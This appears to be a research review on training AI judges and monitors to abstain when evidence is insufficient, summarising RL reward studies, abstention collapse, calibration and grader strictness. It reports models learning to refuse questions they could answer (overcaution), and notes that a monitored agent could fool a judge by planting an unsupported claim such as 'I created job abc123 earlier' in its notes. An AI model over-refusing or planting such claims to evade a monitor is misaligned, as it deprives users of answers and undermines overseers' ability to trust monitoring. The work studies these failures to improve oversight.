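Che and colleagues tested this on trivia questions with Qwen2.5-1.5B. They built a training mix in which the model was right 15–35% of the time on four-fifths of the questions and at least 90% of the time on the rest. The model had to begin with one of two words, one for answering and one for refusing, so the researchers could directly read the probability that it would answer.

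The researchers then looked at 500 held-out questions that the model knew well. In all three runs, its median probability of answering these fell from 100% to below 1% within ten training steps and remained near zero at step 8,000. When they forced it to answer, it still got 94–97% of them right, so it had kept its knowledge.

In a control experiment, the researchers removed the reward signal from the hard questions only and kept everything else the same. The median probability of answering the easy questions stayed at 100%, so the penalties on hard questions had made the model stop answering easy ones. At the end of the collapsed runs, the pushes from the reward and the KL penalty were both essentially zero, as the theory predicts.

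A single run with a 7-billion-parameter model also collapsed within ten steps. The model answered almost nothing for about 6,000 steps and then recovered on most of the easy questions, so a developer who stopped training earlier would have missed the recovery.

The researchers designed the training mix to meet their first condition, so the experiment shows that the collapse can happen but not how often it does. Both models also came from the same family, and neither could refuse in its own words.

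Other studies suggest that the condition matters in practice. *KARL* (Gao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) trained models with TruthRL's reward on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, without supplying documents. The table compares its results with TruthRL's result on CRAG.

| Model and questions | Accuracy when answering, before training | Right, before and after | Abstained after training |
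|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, CRAG with documents | 53% | 48.8%, 56.6% | 24.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Natural Questions | 41% | 38.7%, 34.9% | 53.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Natural Questions | 34% | 23.0%, 11.9% | 83.0% |

With λ = 1, a model that answers every question loses reward if its accuracy is below 50%. The model that started above 50% gave more right answers after training, and the two that started below it gave fewer. More abstention is appropriate on harder questions, but the drop in right answers suggests that these two models also abstained on questions whose answers they had known. Gao and colleagues call this the "abstention trap" and report that models trained with this reward often ended up abstaining on every question.

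### How normalization can move the threshold

GRPO can add a second problem because it divides by the group's standard deviation. Suppose a group has one answer and seven abstentions, and the penalty for an error is 4. If the answer is right, its reward is 1, the group average is 0.125 and the standard deviation is 0.33, so its advantage is about +2.65. If the answer is wrong, its reward is −4, the average is −0.5 and the standard deviation is 1.32, so its advantage is about −2.65.

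The two advantages are the same size, so the penalty has in effect shrunk from 4 to 1. The model now gains by answering whenever it is more than 50% likely to be right, although the developer wanted a threshold of 80%.

Che and colleagues show that this happens when a group usually contains at most one answer, which for groups of eight means an answer rate well below one in eight. When answers are more common, the intended penalty still has an effect. On a question the model gets right 60% of the time, training therefore lowers a high answer rate and raises a very low one, and the rate settles at a level that depends on the group size instead of the harm an error would do. The researchers confirmed part of this by training a very small decision layer on top of a frozen model. Once answers were rare, changing the penalty did not affect how strongly or in which direction training pushed the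 answer rate.

For a monitor, the same arithmetic would erase the difference between two kinds of error. If a developer set a penalty of 100 for missing misconduct and 10 for a false alarm, one wrong verdict grouped with seven abstentions would have an advantage of −2.65 either way. Subtracting the group average without dividing by the standard deviation avoids this problem but doesn't prevent the collapse. Che and colleagues' full-model experiments did not use that division.

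### Honesty as a race

A model's accuracy also changes during training, so a penalty that is too harsh at the start may be acceptable later. Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, tested this on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Their starting model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, got 70.1% of its answers right, so answering everything would break even at a penalty of

0.701 / 0.299 ≈ 2.34.

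They trained copies of the model for 100 steps with penalties on both sides of this value.

| Penalty, compared with 2.34 | Accuracy needed for answering to pay | Abstained on held-out problems |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 times (two runs) | 37% | 1% and 3% |
| 0.8 times | 65% | 3% |
| 1.25 times | 75% | 6% |
| 4 times (two runs) | 90% | At least 99% |

Before training, the model abstained on 2% of the problems. After training at four times the break-even penalty, it abstained even on problems it had solved in all eight attempts before training.

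The run at 1.25 times the break-even penalty kept answering because the model improved quickly enough. Its accuracy on the problems it answered passed 75% within 40 steps, while it was still answering most problems. Answering then earned more than abstaining, so training no longer pushed the model to abstain. At four times the break-even penalty, accuracy rose to only 77–80%, short of the 90% needed, and the model stopped answering.

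Skipping hard problems could explain the rise in accuracy, but accuracy also rose from 71–73% to 79% at the lowest penalty, where the model hardly ever abstained.

The penalty acted more like an on/off switch for abstaining than a cutoff based on the model's success rate. At penalties below 2.34, the model still answered most of the problems on which its success rate was so low that abstaining would have earned more reward on average. At the highest penalty, it abstained on nearly everything. In the run at 1.25 times, the model was somewhat selective. It abstained on 11% of the problems it had solved in at most five of eight attempts, and on 1% of the rest.

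Bottman and Oblomkov also ran an experiment closer to judging, in which a model read a short program and called it correct or buggy. "Correct" always earned a small reward, because no test can prove that a program has no bugs. "Buggy" earned a larger reward, but only if the model gave an input that made the program fail. "Correct" was therefore the safe answer, like "I don't know" on the mathematics problems.

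The first column of the table shows the average reward for trying to find a bug in a buggy program, divided by the reward for just saying "correct". The other columns show how a 3-billion-parameter coding model performed after 100 steps.

| Reward for trying, relative to "correct" | Buggy programs called buggy | Correct programs called correct |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 66% | 80% |
| 0.95 | 0% | 100% |
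| 2 | 74% | 79% |
| 3 | 93% | 45% |

The model stopped reporting bugs when the reward for trying was slightly smaller than the reward for the safe verdict, and it called more than half of the correct programs buggy when the reward for trying was three times as large. Training on one kind of program changed its verdicts on the other, much as training on hard trivia questions made Che and colleagues' model stop answering easy ones. Rewarding a model for abstaining on incomplete records might likewise make it abstain on complete ones, though none of these studies tested this.

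In a related logic task, the internal activations of collapsed models still separated true claims from false ones. This is further evidence that a model can stop reporting something it can still detect.

Because of this race, it may help to start with lenient rewards and make them stricter once the model has improved. Bottman and Oblomkov tested this on the logic task. After a lenient phase, a model gave the honest verdict at least 67% of the time under a reward that had reduced the untrained version's rate to 4–15%. They haven't tested the schedule on abstention, where it would mean starting with a small penalty and raising it as accuracy improves.

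### Adjusting the reward to each question

Some remedies vary the reward for abstaining with the question's difficulty. They estimate difficulty from several of the model's responses to the same question, because if most attempts fail, the question is probably beyond the model.

*TIAR* (Pan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) starts with TruthRL's reward and calculates *p*, the share of a group's answers that are right, ignoring abstentions. It then adds 1 − 2*p* to the advantage of every abstention in that group. Each abstention's advantage therefore rises by 0.67 if one of six answers is right and falls by 0.67 if five of six are.

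They make this adjustment after normalization, because adding it to the reward itself would raise the group average on hard questions and so reduce the advantage of the rare right answers. When they tried that version, average accuracy fell from 67.1% to 66.3%.

The evidence for TIAR is weak. It did better than TruthRL on 17 of 31 datasets, which is close to what chance would give, and each result comes from a single training run. According to the abstract, TIAR has the best abstention scores in five of six categories, but the results section lists only one such category for Llama and two for Qwen. TIAR also makes no adjustment when every response in a group abstains, so it can't help a model that already always abstains.

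KARL uses a simpler rule. If any response in the group is right, right answers earn +1, while wrong answers and abstentions earn −1. If none is right, abstentions earn +1 and wrong answers −1. To avoid the abstention trap, Gao and colleagues train in two stages. The first uses an ordinary right-or-wrong reward on part of the data so the model keeps attempting answers, and the second uses the new rule throughout.

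| Training of Llama-3.1-8B on Natural Questions | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.7% | 55.3% | 6.0% |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 56.3% | 43.7% | 0.0% |
| TruthRL's reward | 34.9% | 11.5% | 53.6% |
| KARL | 42.7% | 16.7% | 40.6% |

KARL recovered some of the right answers lost under TruthRL's reward, but it also made more errors. It scores higher than TruthRL if the penalty for an error is less than 1.5 times the credit for a right answer, and lower if the penalty is larger.

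Bottman and Oblomkov also describe AWA-RL (2026), a method for search agents that adjusts the abstention reward as training progresses. It reflects the same idea that a fixed reward is a poor fit for a model whose abilities are changing.

These methods would need changes before they could train a judge with two verdicts. If the judge guesses at random on a thin record, a group of eight responses contains at least one right verdict 99.6% of the time, so KARL would treat almost every thin record as decidable and penalize abstention. About half the guesses would be right, so TIAR's average adjustment would be close to zero.

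Both methods would do worse with a judge that always passes thin records. If 99.5% of the runs behind those records are harmless, nearly all the judge's verdicts are right, and both methods would teach it to keep passing them. They measure whether the model tends to be right, and a judge can be right about a run even when the record contains no evidence.

### Reporting confidence and setting the threshold later

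Che and colleagues propose taking abstention out of training. The model always answers and reports its confidence, which is graded with a *proper scoring rule*. Such a rule gives the highest average score to a model that reports its true probability of being right. The developer applies a confidence threshold only when the model is in use, and the system abstains when an answer falls below it.

The *Brier score* is a proper scoring rule. If *Y* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, a reported confidence of *c* earns

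1 − (*Y* − *c*)².

Suppose a model's true probability of being right is 0.7. If it reports 0.7, it earns 1 − 0.3² = 0.91 when it is right and 1 − 0.7² = 0.51 when it is wrong, for an average of

0.7 × 0.91 + 0.3 × 0.51 = 0.79.

Other reports earn less on average:

| Reported confidence | Average score |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 |
| 0.7 | 0.79 |
| 1 | 0.70 |

Training pushes the reported confidence *c* by 2(*q* − *c*), where *q* is the true probability. If *q* is 0.7 and the model reports 0, the push is 1.4. A model that reports far too little confidence gets a large correction because it still answers every question and training scores every answer, whereas a model that has nearly stopped answering gets almost no correction.

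The Brier score isn't enough by itself, because it rewards a model more for knowing whether its answer is right than for getting it right. A model that is right 30% of the time and reports a confidence of 0.3 averages 0.79, but it could earn 1 by deliberately giving wrong answers and reporting 0. Che and colleagues prevent this by adding a bonus of more than 1 for right answers. With a bonus of 2, the honest attempt averages 1.39 and the deliberate error still earns 1.

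The training score must also not depend on the threshold. In a simulation where every confidence below a threshold of 0.75 earned the same score, the reported confidence drifted to 0.7499 and stopped there, because below the threshold the model again had nothing to learn from.

On the trivia mix where the other version had stopped answering, this method raised the 1.5-billion-parameter model's coverage from 47% to 78–81% over three runs, with a threshold of 82%, and its accuracy from 43% to 69%. In a single run, the 7-billion-parameter model ended with 98% coverage and 94% accuracy. The researchers used a small added component to read the confidence from the models' internal state. They didn't test whether the models could learn to state it in words, which a developer using a judge through an ordinary interface would need.

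On competition mathematics, Mohamadi and colleagues got the opposite result when they compared Reinforced Hesitation with a model trained to state its confidence in words. The two did about equally well when errors had no penalty, but Reinforced Hesitation scored higher at every other penalty, especially the large ones. Most of the model's answers were right to begin with, so training pushed it less towards abstaining than in Che and colleagues' trivia mix. A three-way reward may therefore work better when a model is already accurate, while a confidence report may be safer when the model is often wrong. No single experiment has compared the methods in both situations.

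If a judge reports its confidence, a developer can change the threshold when reviewers become busier or errors become more harmful, without training a new model. The developer can also use labelled cases to set the threshold, as Jung and colleagues did. With three-way rewards, each penalty needed its own model, because a single model given the penalty in its prompt barely responded to it.

But a proper scoring rule doesn't teach a monitor to notice a missing record. The calibrated monitor that was 99.5% confident about an empty record would already earn the best possible average score. Teaching it to detect missing evidence requires a training signal other than whether its verdicts are right, such as a reward for naming what is missing.

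## Training a judge to recognise missing evidence

A developer can train a judge to recognise missing evidence by labelling each training record as sufficient or insufficient and rewarding the judge for abstaining only when the record is insufficient. A "pass" on an empty record then gets no reward, even if the run was harmless.

The methods in this section train on a mix of cases with sufficient and insufficient evidence, and most of them penalize the model for answering "cannot tell" when the evidence is sufficient. Some also require the model to name what is missing. Most of the methods were developed for models that answer questions.

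### Labels and rewards

*Pause or Fabricate?* (2026) has a good method for making the labels. It removes one sentence containing a number from a problem, then asks a language model whether the problem still has a solution. If it doesn't, the sentence was essential and the shortened problem becomes an insufficient case. Otherwise the sentence was redundant. A developer could do the same with agent runs by hiding either the query result that shows who created job abc123 or an unrelated file listing. Without examples of redundant removals, a judge could learn to abstain whenever anything is missing.

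A typical reward looks like this:

| Record | Right verdict | Wrong verdict | "Cannot tell" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sufficient | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Insufficient | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Let *s* be the probability that the record is sufficient, given what the judge can see, and *p* the probability that its verdict is right if so. A verdict earns *s* × *p* on average, and "cannot tell" earns (1 − *s*) − *s*. Abstaining is therefore better when

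*s* < 1/(2 + *p*).

With *p* = 90%, the judge should abstain when *s* is below about 34%. Without the penalty for abstaining on sufficient records, the threshold would rise to 1/(1 + *p*), or about 53%, and the judge would abstain more often.

### Refusing to act on weak evidence

Yin (2026), in *Trainable Boundary-Keeping Where No Formal Answer Exists*, tested this kind of training on a task close to judging, in which the model reads a causal claim and has to recognize when the evidence doesn't support it. In a typical flawed claim, a third factor could explain the result, or the data leave out people who didn't respond.

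Some prompts asked the model to evaluate the claim. Others just told it to act on the analysis, so it had to object without being asked. Yin compared four models with 14 billion parameters:

- **Baseline:** Qwen2.5-14B, an ordinary instruction-following model.
- **Reasoning model:** R1-Distill-14B, which has general reasoning training but none aimed at weak evidence.
- **Trained model:** the baseline after supervised fine-tuning, in which it imitated 1,063 example responses, and then GRPO. A language model supplied the GRPO reward, with a penalty for refusing sound claims.
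- **Placebo:** the baseline after the same procedure, but with the example responses shuffled so that they no longer matched the claims.

| Model | Refused flawed claims when asked to evaluate | Refused flawed claims when told to act | Refused sound claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 75–85% | 25% | 8.9% |
| Reasoning model | 60–75% | 10% | 28.5% |
| Trained model | 100% | 100% | 1.1% |
| Placebo | 7.5% | 5% | 91.1% |

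The first two columns cover 40 responses per model and count only correct refusals. The last column covers 281 sound claims (270 for the reasoning model). The baseline could already spot most of the flaws when asked, so the training mainly taught it to object without being asked.

The placebo shows that practice at writing refusals isn't enough. It was fine-tuned on scrambled examples and rejected nearly every sound claim. Its responses to flawed claims rarely counted as correct, probably because it had learned objections that belonged to other claims. The later GRPO stage used the right target behaviours, but 60 steps of it didn't fix these problems.

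Yin's results have several limitations. The raters were two sessions with AI models whose identities Yin didn't record. They agreed on all 160 responses to the prompts that told the models to act, but nobody compared their ratings with those of human experts. The figures for sound claims came from an automatic judge. On flawed claims, the same kind of judge had rated 56.2% of the placebo's responses correct, while the raters accepted only 5%.

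The 40 responses also came from repeated runs of just eight task templates. Yin treats the responses as independent and gives 91.2% as the lower end of the trained model's 95% confidence interval. If we count templates instead, eight successes out of eight give a lower end of about 68%. The training prompts came from the same task families, and Yin didn't document whether any items overlapped. Only five of the sound claims were explicitly held out from training, and the trained model accepted all five.

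Supervised fine-tuning alone also reached 100%, so the experiment can't show whether GRPO added anything. The raters almost never saw any of the four models actively check the numbers. The trained model identified the specific flaw in each claim, but it may have recognized a familiar type of problem without working through the figures, which a monitor would need to do to compare a total with a log.

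### From noticing a gap to abstaining

*Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information* (Gu, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that models often notice missing information while reasoning but answer anyway. On questions with insufficient information, a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model noticed that information was missing 45.3% of the time but abstained only 18.6%.

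*Judge-Then-Solve* makes the model decide whether a question is answerable before trying to solve it. In one example, Jenny gives away a third and a quarter of a pizza and eats two slices, and the question is how many slices are left. The model first lists what it knows, then checks whether anything is missing (here, the total number of slices), and writes "answerable" or "unanswerable". If it writes "unanswerable", it must stop reasoning and abstain.

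The model learns this format from 1,091 examples and then trains with GRPO. A response earns 1 point for following the format and 1 more if its final answer matches its own judgement. If it earns both, it also receives the reward in the table above. An adjustment of up to 0.1 favours shorter responses when the model fails to abstain and longer ones when it gets an answerable question wrong.

For comparison, Gu and colleagues trained the same models with GRPO but without the judge-first format.

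| Model and training | Noticed the gap | Abstained | Answered sufficient questions | Right, among those answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, none | 45.3% | 18.6% | 100% | 91.8% |
| DeepSeek, ordinary GRPO | 64.7% | 52.7% | 99.4% | 90.3% |
| DeepSeek, Judge-Then-Solve | 88.7% | 88.5% | 92.4% | 86.8% |
| Qwen3-30B, none | 52.9% | 21.1% | 100% | 97.5% |
| Qwen3-30B, ordinary GRPO | 69.4% | 63.6% | 99.0% | 96.1% |
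| Qwen3-30B, Judge-Then-Solve | 72.9% | 72.4% | 94.7% | 93.4% |

After Judge-Then-Solve training, both models abstained on more than 99% of the questions where they noticed a gap. This is partly a result of the format, which turns noticing into a written decision that the model must follow. The overall abstention rate is more informative, and Qwen3 still answered more than a quarter of the questions it should have declined. Without training, Qwen3 noticed almost as many gaps (72.8%) and abstained on 65.8% of the questions when a prompt told it to check for missing information.

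Gu and colleagues describe the decline in performance on questions with sufficient evidence as mild. But their accuracy figures seem to cover only the questions a model answered, since one version is listed as 89.0% correct though it answered only 76.8% of questions. If so, the DeepSeek model's correct answers fell from about 92% to 80% of all questions with sufficient evidence, and Qwen3's fell from about 97% to 88%.

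Fine-tuning on the format without GRPO made Qwen3 much too cautious, and it answered only 76.8% of the questions that had sufficient evidence. Adding GRPO raised this to about 95%. Examples alone therefore weren't enough, unlike in Yin's experiment. Gu and colleagues trained each version only once.

Models' internal activations also suggest that recognising a problem and declining to answer are separate. In *Recognition–Refusal Misalignment in LLMs*, Du and Hu (2026) studied impossible questions, such as the value of cot(−540°), which is undefined. In models with 1.7 to 70 billion parameters, a single direction in the activations separated possible from impossible questions before the model began to answer. This direction was almost unrelated to the one that controls refusals of harmful requests. Pushing the activations along the first direction changed how often the models treated impossible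 questions as invalid, so the models had a usable signal that their normal refusal behaviour didn't use.

### Rewarding the model for naming the gap

A model can answer "cannot tell" without understanding the record, so *Abstain-R1* (Liang, Zhai and Kang, 2026) rewards a useful abstention more. On an unanswerable question, the model receives 0.3 for answering "I don't know", 1.0 if it also correctly explains what is missing, and 0 for any other response. On an answerable question, it receives 1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one and −1 for "I don't know".

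Under this reward, a model that can't identify the missing evidence gains less by abstaining. If its answers to answerable questions are right 90% of the time, it should abstain only when the chance that the question is answerable is below about 14%. For a model with the same accuracy that can always identify the missing evidence, the threshold rises to about 34%.

Another model checks each explanation against a reference. For example, if a question asks for *x*² + *y* and never defines *y*, the explanation must identify *y* as the problem. The checker is strict. In a sample of 174 explanations, a stronger model accepted 153. The checker accepted only 59 of those, plus 2 that the stronger model rejected. Good explanations therefore often earned only 0.3, but bad ones rarely earned the full reward.

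Liang and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model with fine-tuning and then GRPO. The table shows the effect of leaving out each part.

| Training | Answerable: right | Answerable: "I don't know" | Unanswerable: "I don't know" | Unanswerable: also named the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.8% | 18.8% | 9.4% | 0.6% |
| Full method | 57.2% | 20.4% | 68.1% | 55.1% |
| No penalty for false "I don't know" | 46.1% | 36.2% | 82.4% | 63.8% |
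| No reward for naming the gap | 55.9% | 17.2% | 64.5% | 50.2% |
| No fine-tuning before GRPO | 53.3% | 12.5% | 65.1% | 8.5% |
| No unanswerable questions | 67.5% | 0.5% | 4.4% | 3.1% |

Removing the penalty raised false refusals from 20.4% to 36.2%. The reward for naming the gap had a smaller effect, adding about 5 percentage points to the share of gaps correctly named. Most of the judge's ability to name gaps came from the fine-tuning examples.

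Liang and colleagues' method raised accuracy on answerable questions from 48.8% to 57.2%, and they conclude from this that it preserves performance on those questions. The same training without unanswerable questions raised accuracy to 67.5%, so learning to abstain reduced the gain by about 10 points.

The skill also didn't carry over to a longer task. In *Not Until the Evidence Says So*, Bi, Wang and Ma (2026) gave Abstain-R1 case files from investigations of accidents, vehicle defects and similar incidents. The model had to request evidence over several turns and then either close the case with a cause or leave it open. In 44% of runs, it never stated a decision. Its balanced accuracy was 27.9%, below the 39.2% of the 3-billion-parameter model it was built from.

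A judge might be easier to train in this way than a question-answering model. If the developer hides part of a complete agent run, the hidden part is the reference explanation, and software could check whether the judge named the right event or file.

### Judges that reward abstention

A reward model can also learn to favour another model's abstentions. Franzone, Noël and colleagues (2026), in *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention*, trained reward models to compare two responses to a legal question, given a set of retrieved passages. The models should prefer an answer to an abstention if the passages contain the evidence, and the abstention if they don't. These judges can't abstain themselves, because they always pick one of the two responses.

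The researchers started with 100 questions about criminal law in the Australian state of Victoria. To make a question unanswerable, they replaced the supporting passage and everything else on the same topic with other passages. Four language models wrote the responses. The training method, *direct preference optimization*, raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one.

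In the original pairs, abstentions were much shorter than answers. They averaged 12 tokens against 104 when abstaining was right, and 11 against 94 when answering was right. This was a serious flaw because Franzone and colleagues score a response by the probability that the model assigns to its text, and length can distort that score. They therefore rewrote the abstentions to be about as long as the answers. Training Ministral-8B on the rewritten legal pairs together with general ones raised its accuracy on the legal benchmark from 59.3% to 84.9%. With the original legal pairs, it reached only 66.0%.

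However, the rewriting seems to have created a new shortcut. According to the printed prompts, the researchers replaced short abstentions with longer ones when the abstention should win, and with invented answers when it should lose. In the rewritten pairs, an abstention therefore always beats an answer. A judge could do well on these pairs by preferring every abstention, so the 84.9% doesn't show that it can identify when abstaining is right.

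A general benchmark gives better evidence because it includes pairs with sufficient passages as well as pairs with insufficient ones. After fine-tuning, the model preferred the abstention in 78% of the insufficient pairs, up from 30%, and the answer in 93% of the sufficient pairs, up from 74%. Each figure covers only about 50 pairs, but a general preference for abstention would not easily explain both improvements.

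### The case for two outputs

These results support training a judge to fill in the two fields described earlier, one giving a probability for each verdict and the other giving the probability that the record is sufficient. This is an inference, because none of these studies trained a judge this way.

Training a judge with a single "cannot tell" label discards information about risk. Suppose two records are missing the same log. One is for a routine file read with a 0.5% chance of misconduct, and the other is for a payment to a new account with a 40% chance. A judge trained to answer "cannot tell" for both gives a reviewer no reason to check the payment first.

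A developer who has the complete runs can train the judge on copies with some of the evidence removed. For every copy, the judge gives one probability for its verdict and another that the evidence is sufficient. A proper scoring rule would grade the first against what really happened and the second against the copy's sufficiency label. Because the judge must give both numbers every time, it can't learn to abstain on every case during training.

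Ordinary software could then choose the action. With the earlier losses, where passing is best below a 1% risk and review is best between 1% and 90%, the rules might be:

| Risk of misconduct | Sufficiency | Action |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | High | Pass |
| 0.5% | Low | Fetch the missing evidence if that is cheap, otherwise pass and mark as unchecked |
| 40% | High | Send to a stronger judge or a person |
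| 40% | Low | Fetch the missing evidence, then judge again |

Using software to apply these rules closes the gap Gu and colleagues found, because the software doesn't accept a verdict when the judge reports low sufficiency.

Xu recommends a similar division for fact-checking, in which the panel still produces a verdict and a separate controller decides whether to release it. The controller should keep the judge's full reply, because even a self-contradictory reply can be useful. Across the ten judges in *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?*, 19 of 27 self-contradictory replies included passage assessments that would have given the right verdict.

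Neither number would reliably reveal conflicting evidence, as the face-mask example showed, so a third output for conflict would probably help.

### Learning the surface marks of a gap

A trained judge may learn what insufficient records usually look like instead of checking what they contain. If most of the insufficient records in training came from one platform, for example, the judge could learn to distrust that platform. The rewritten legal pairs show how easily a training set can pick up this kind of misleading cue. *Evidence Absence Is Not Evidence Insufficiency* (2026) examines shortcuts that models can learn from how researchers construct "not enough information" cases. *ChainCheck* (2026) tests whether the edit that removes the evidence can reveal the answer, and warns that near-perfect sufficiency scores can hide this problem.

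In the investigation cases used by Bi and colleagues, the source of a case is a strong mark of this kind. Most aviation and vehicle-defect cases ended without an official cause, while most cases from the other transport and safety boards ended with one. A rule that looked only at the source had a balanced accuracy of 83.0%, and their best trained model scored 83.3%. But within each source, where the rule can score only 50%, the model averaged 74.1%, so it was not relying on the source alone.

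They also ran a more direct test on 23 cases that should be closed, removing either the evidence for the conclusion or the same number of other items. A model that relies on the evidence should close far fewer cases when that evidence is missing than when the other items are.

| Model | Closed, other items removed | Closed, key evidence removed | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B, untrained | 92.8% | 87.0% | 5.8 |
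| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 100% | 92.8% | 7.2 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, fine-tuned | 52.2% | 26.1% | 26.1 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, fine-tuned and then GRPO | 76.8% | 60.9% | 15.9 |

Fine-tuning made the model's decisions depend much more on the evidence. The next stage, GRPO, rewarded only the decision to close or leave open. It raised balanced accuracy from 69.2% to 83.3% but made the decisions depend less on the evidence, even though the researchers had balanced the labels within each source for this stage. The sample is small, but the result suggests that a judge's accuracy can improve while it relies less on the evidence.

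Rewarding better explanations didn't solve the problem. When Bi and colleagues added a graded checklist to every reward, the model closed only 17.4% of the cases it should have closed. The fine-tuned model also identified the specific missing evidence in only 32% of the cases it left open. An untrained judge that abstains less often may still be better at naming what is missing. Gemini scored 0.96 out of 1 for the gaps it named, compared with 0.38 for the fine-tuned model.

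How well a model abstains also depends on the type of gap. The four models that wrote Franzone and colleagues' legal answers correctly abstained 95% of the time when the replacement passages were random. When the passages were picked by a search method for their relevance to the question, the abstention rate fell to about 74% for two of the search methods. A judge trained on random replacements could learn to recognize irrelevant text and still miss a gap in a record that looks relevant throughout. Agent records with missing evidence usually look this way, because what remains comes from the same run.

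Some evidence suggests that models can learn more than surface cues. Abstain-R1's abstention rate rose from 35.8% to 60.6% on a set of unanswerable questions about little-known facts that was not used in its training. The rate did not rise on unanswerable exam-style questions.

A judge can also recognize a real gap and then accept false information that fills it. In an example from *Models Verify Sufficiency, Not Validity* (2026), a model had to work out the total price of 14 items. When the prompt added only that the seller was born in Ohio, the model replied that it couldn't determine the total. When the prompt added an invented price of $3 each, it answered $42 without comment.

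A monitored agent could exploit this by writing "I created job abc123 earlier" in its own notes. The record would then contain a claim of ownership but no evidence for it. A training set should therefore include records that contain an unsupported claim instead of the missing evidence, and label those records insufficient too.

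## How overuse of "cannot tell" can be detected

A judge that has learned to abstain on thin records may also abstain on complete ones. To find out, a developer needs test records labelled as sufficient or insufficient, and two measures:

- *Abstention recall* is the share of insufficient cases on which the judge abstains.
- The *false abstention rate* is the share of sufficient cases on which it abstains.

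Suppose a judge reads 1,000 records, of which 100 are insufficient. It abstains on 70 of those and on 45 of the other 900. Its recall is 70% and its false abstention rate is 5%.

Some studies instead report *precision*, the share of abstentions that were justified. In this example, precision is 70/115, or 61%. But if only 10 of the 1,000 records were insufficient, the same judge would make 7 justified abstentions and about 50 unjustified ones, and its precision would fall to 12%. A difference in precision between two platforms may therefore only reflect how often each platform's logs have gaps.

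Both rates can still hide a serious fault. Suppose 1,000 complete records include 30 payments to new accounts, and the judge abstains on 30 records. Its false abstention rate is 3% whether those abstentions are scattered at random or all fall on the payments to new accounts. If they are scattered, we would expect about one of them to fall on such a payment. If they all fall on these payments, the judge never rules on a payment to a new account, even though the records are complete.

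A developer can distinguish random abstentions from abstentions concentrated in one kind of case only by calculating the rate for each kind separately. This takes few examples if the judge abstains on most cases of one kind. A judge that abstains at random on 3% of cases would abstain on three or more out of ten only about 0.3% of the time, so ten complete records of each kind would be enough to reveal the problem.

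### How a strict judge can remove a category

*Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (Yue and Vance, 2026) shows how a model can lose a whole category in training. In 814 reinforcement learning runs, Yue and Vance trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B to answer trivia questions from memory or say "I don't know". An answer scored 1 if the grader accepted it and 0 if not, while "I don't know" scored 0.5, so answering had the higher expected score only when the model was more likely right than wrong.

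The runs differed mainly in the grader. Some used an answer key. Others used one of five judges that were about the same size as the trained models and had no reference answers. A third group used a much stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 5.5, and a fourth used artificial graders with planted errors.

At its default setting, the judge Qwen3.5-9B accepted so many wrong answers that the trained models learned to answer everything. The researchers therefore made the judges stricter, in the extreme case until they accepted only 35% of the untrained model's answers. Since 83% of Llama's answers were right, any grader this strict must reject at least

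1 − 0.35/0.83 ≈ 58%

of the right ones. A judge's own doubts determine which ones it rejects.

The Qwen judge disproportionately rejected answers about the capitals of states that no longer exist. Llama's 750 training questions included 17 about such capitals. Llama answered 12 of them correctly, and the judge rejected 11 of those correct answers. It rejected "Rome" as the capital of the Roman Republic, for example, because it gave the answer a 96% probability of being correct and the threshold at this setting was about 98%.

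After training, Llama answered "I don't know" when asked about 98% of the 187 former-state capitals it could name before. None of these capitals had appeared in training. It refused to answer for only 1% of present-day capitals. The table shows Llama's results with different graders.

| Grader | "I don't know" on ordinary test questions | Known former-state capitals refused |
|---|---|---|
| Answer key | 10% | 2% |
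| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 7% | 0% |
| Qwen judge, default | 1% | 0% |
| Qwen judge, as lenient as the answer key | 26% | 42% |
| Qwen judge, accepts 35% | 61% | 98% |
| Vote of five judges, accepts 35% | 65% | 95% |
| Agreement with its own earlier samples | 19% | 11% |

The fourth row matters most in practice because a developer might well choose that setting. It cut Llama's wrong answers from 18% of the test questions to 6% and barely changed its overall reward. The Mistral judge removed a similar share of the capitals at that setting (38%), but the Gemma and OLMo judges removed only 3% and 7%. Results also varied a lot between runs, from 10% to 68% with the Qwen judge.

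Strictness alone explains part of the loss at the 35% setting. One test used the answer key but rejected right answers at random, so that Llama abstained about as often. Llama then refused roughly half of the former-state capitals. At the more lenient setting, random rejections removed only 4–5%.

### Twelve verdicts edited by hand

To find the cause, Yue and Vance replaced the judge in training with a fixed list of its rejections for the training questions. They then changed only the verdicts on the twelve former-state answers.

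With a copy of the strict Mistral judge's rejections, Llama refused 31% of the unseen capitals when none of the twelve was rejected, 85% when four were, and 97% when all twelve were. With a copy of the Qwen judge's rejections at the lenient setting, Llama refused 5% when all twelve were accepted and 90% when all were rejected.

Ordinary monitoring would probably have missed the second result. The models that had lost the category answered "I don't know" to 6% of the ordinary test questions, compared with 8% for the models that had kept it. Only 11 of the 750 test questions were about a former-state capital that Llama could name, so abstaining on all of them could add at most 1.5 percentage points to the abstention rate. The average reward fell from 74.1 to 71.4 out of 100, which a developer could easily mistake for variation between runs.

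The trained models also separated the two kinds of question more sharply than their judges did. At its strictest setting, the OLMo judge rejected 84% of the former-state capitals that Llama got right and 46% of the present-day ones. The Llama models it trained refused 89% and 5%, respectively, which is close to a rule of refusing one kind of question and answering the other.

By contrast, a grader's information about individual answers barely helped models on new questions. Models trained with the answer key, Sonnet or a judge given the reference answer got about one more new question in a hundred right than models trained on their own earlier answers. This makes sense because a model can identify what kind of question it is answering but doesn't have the grader's information.

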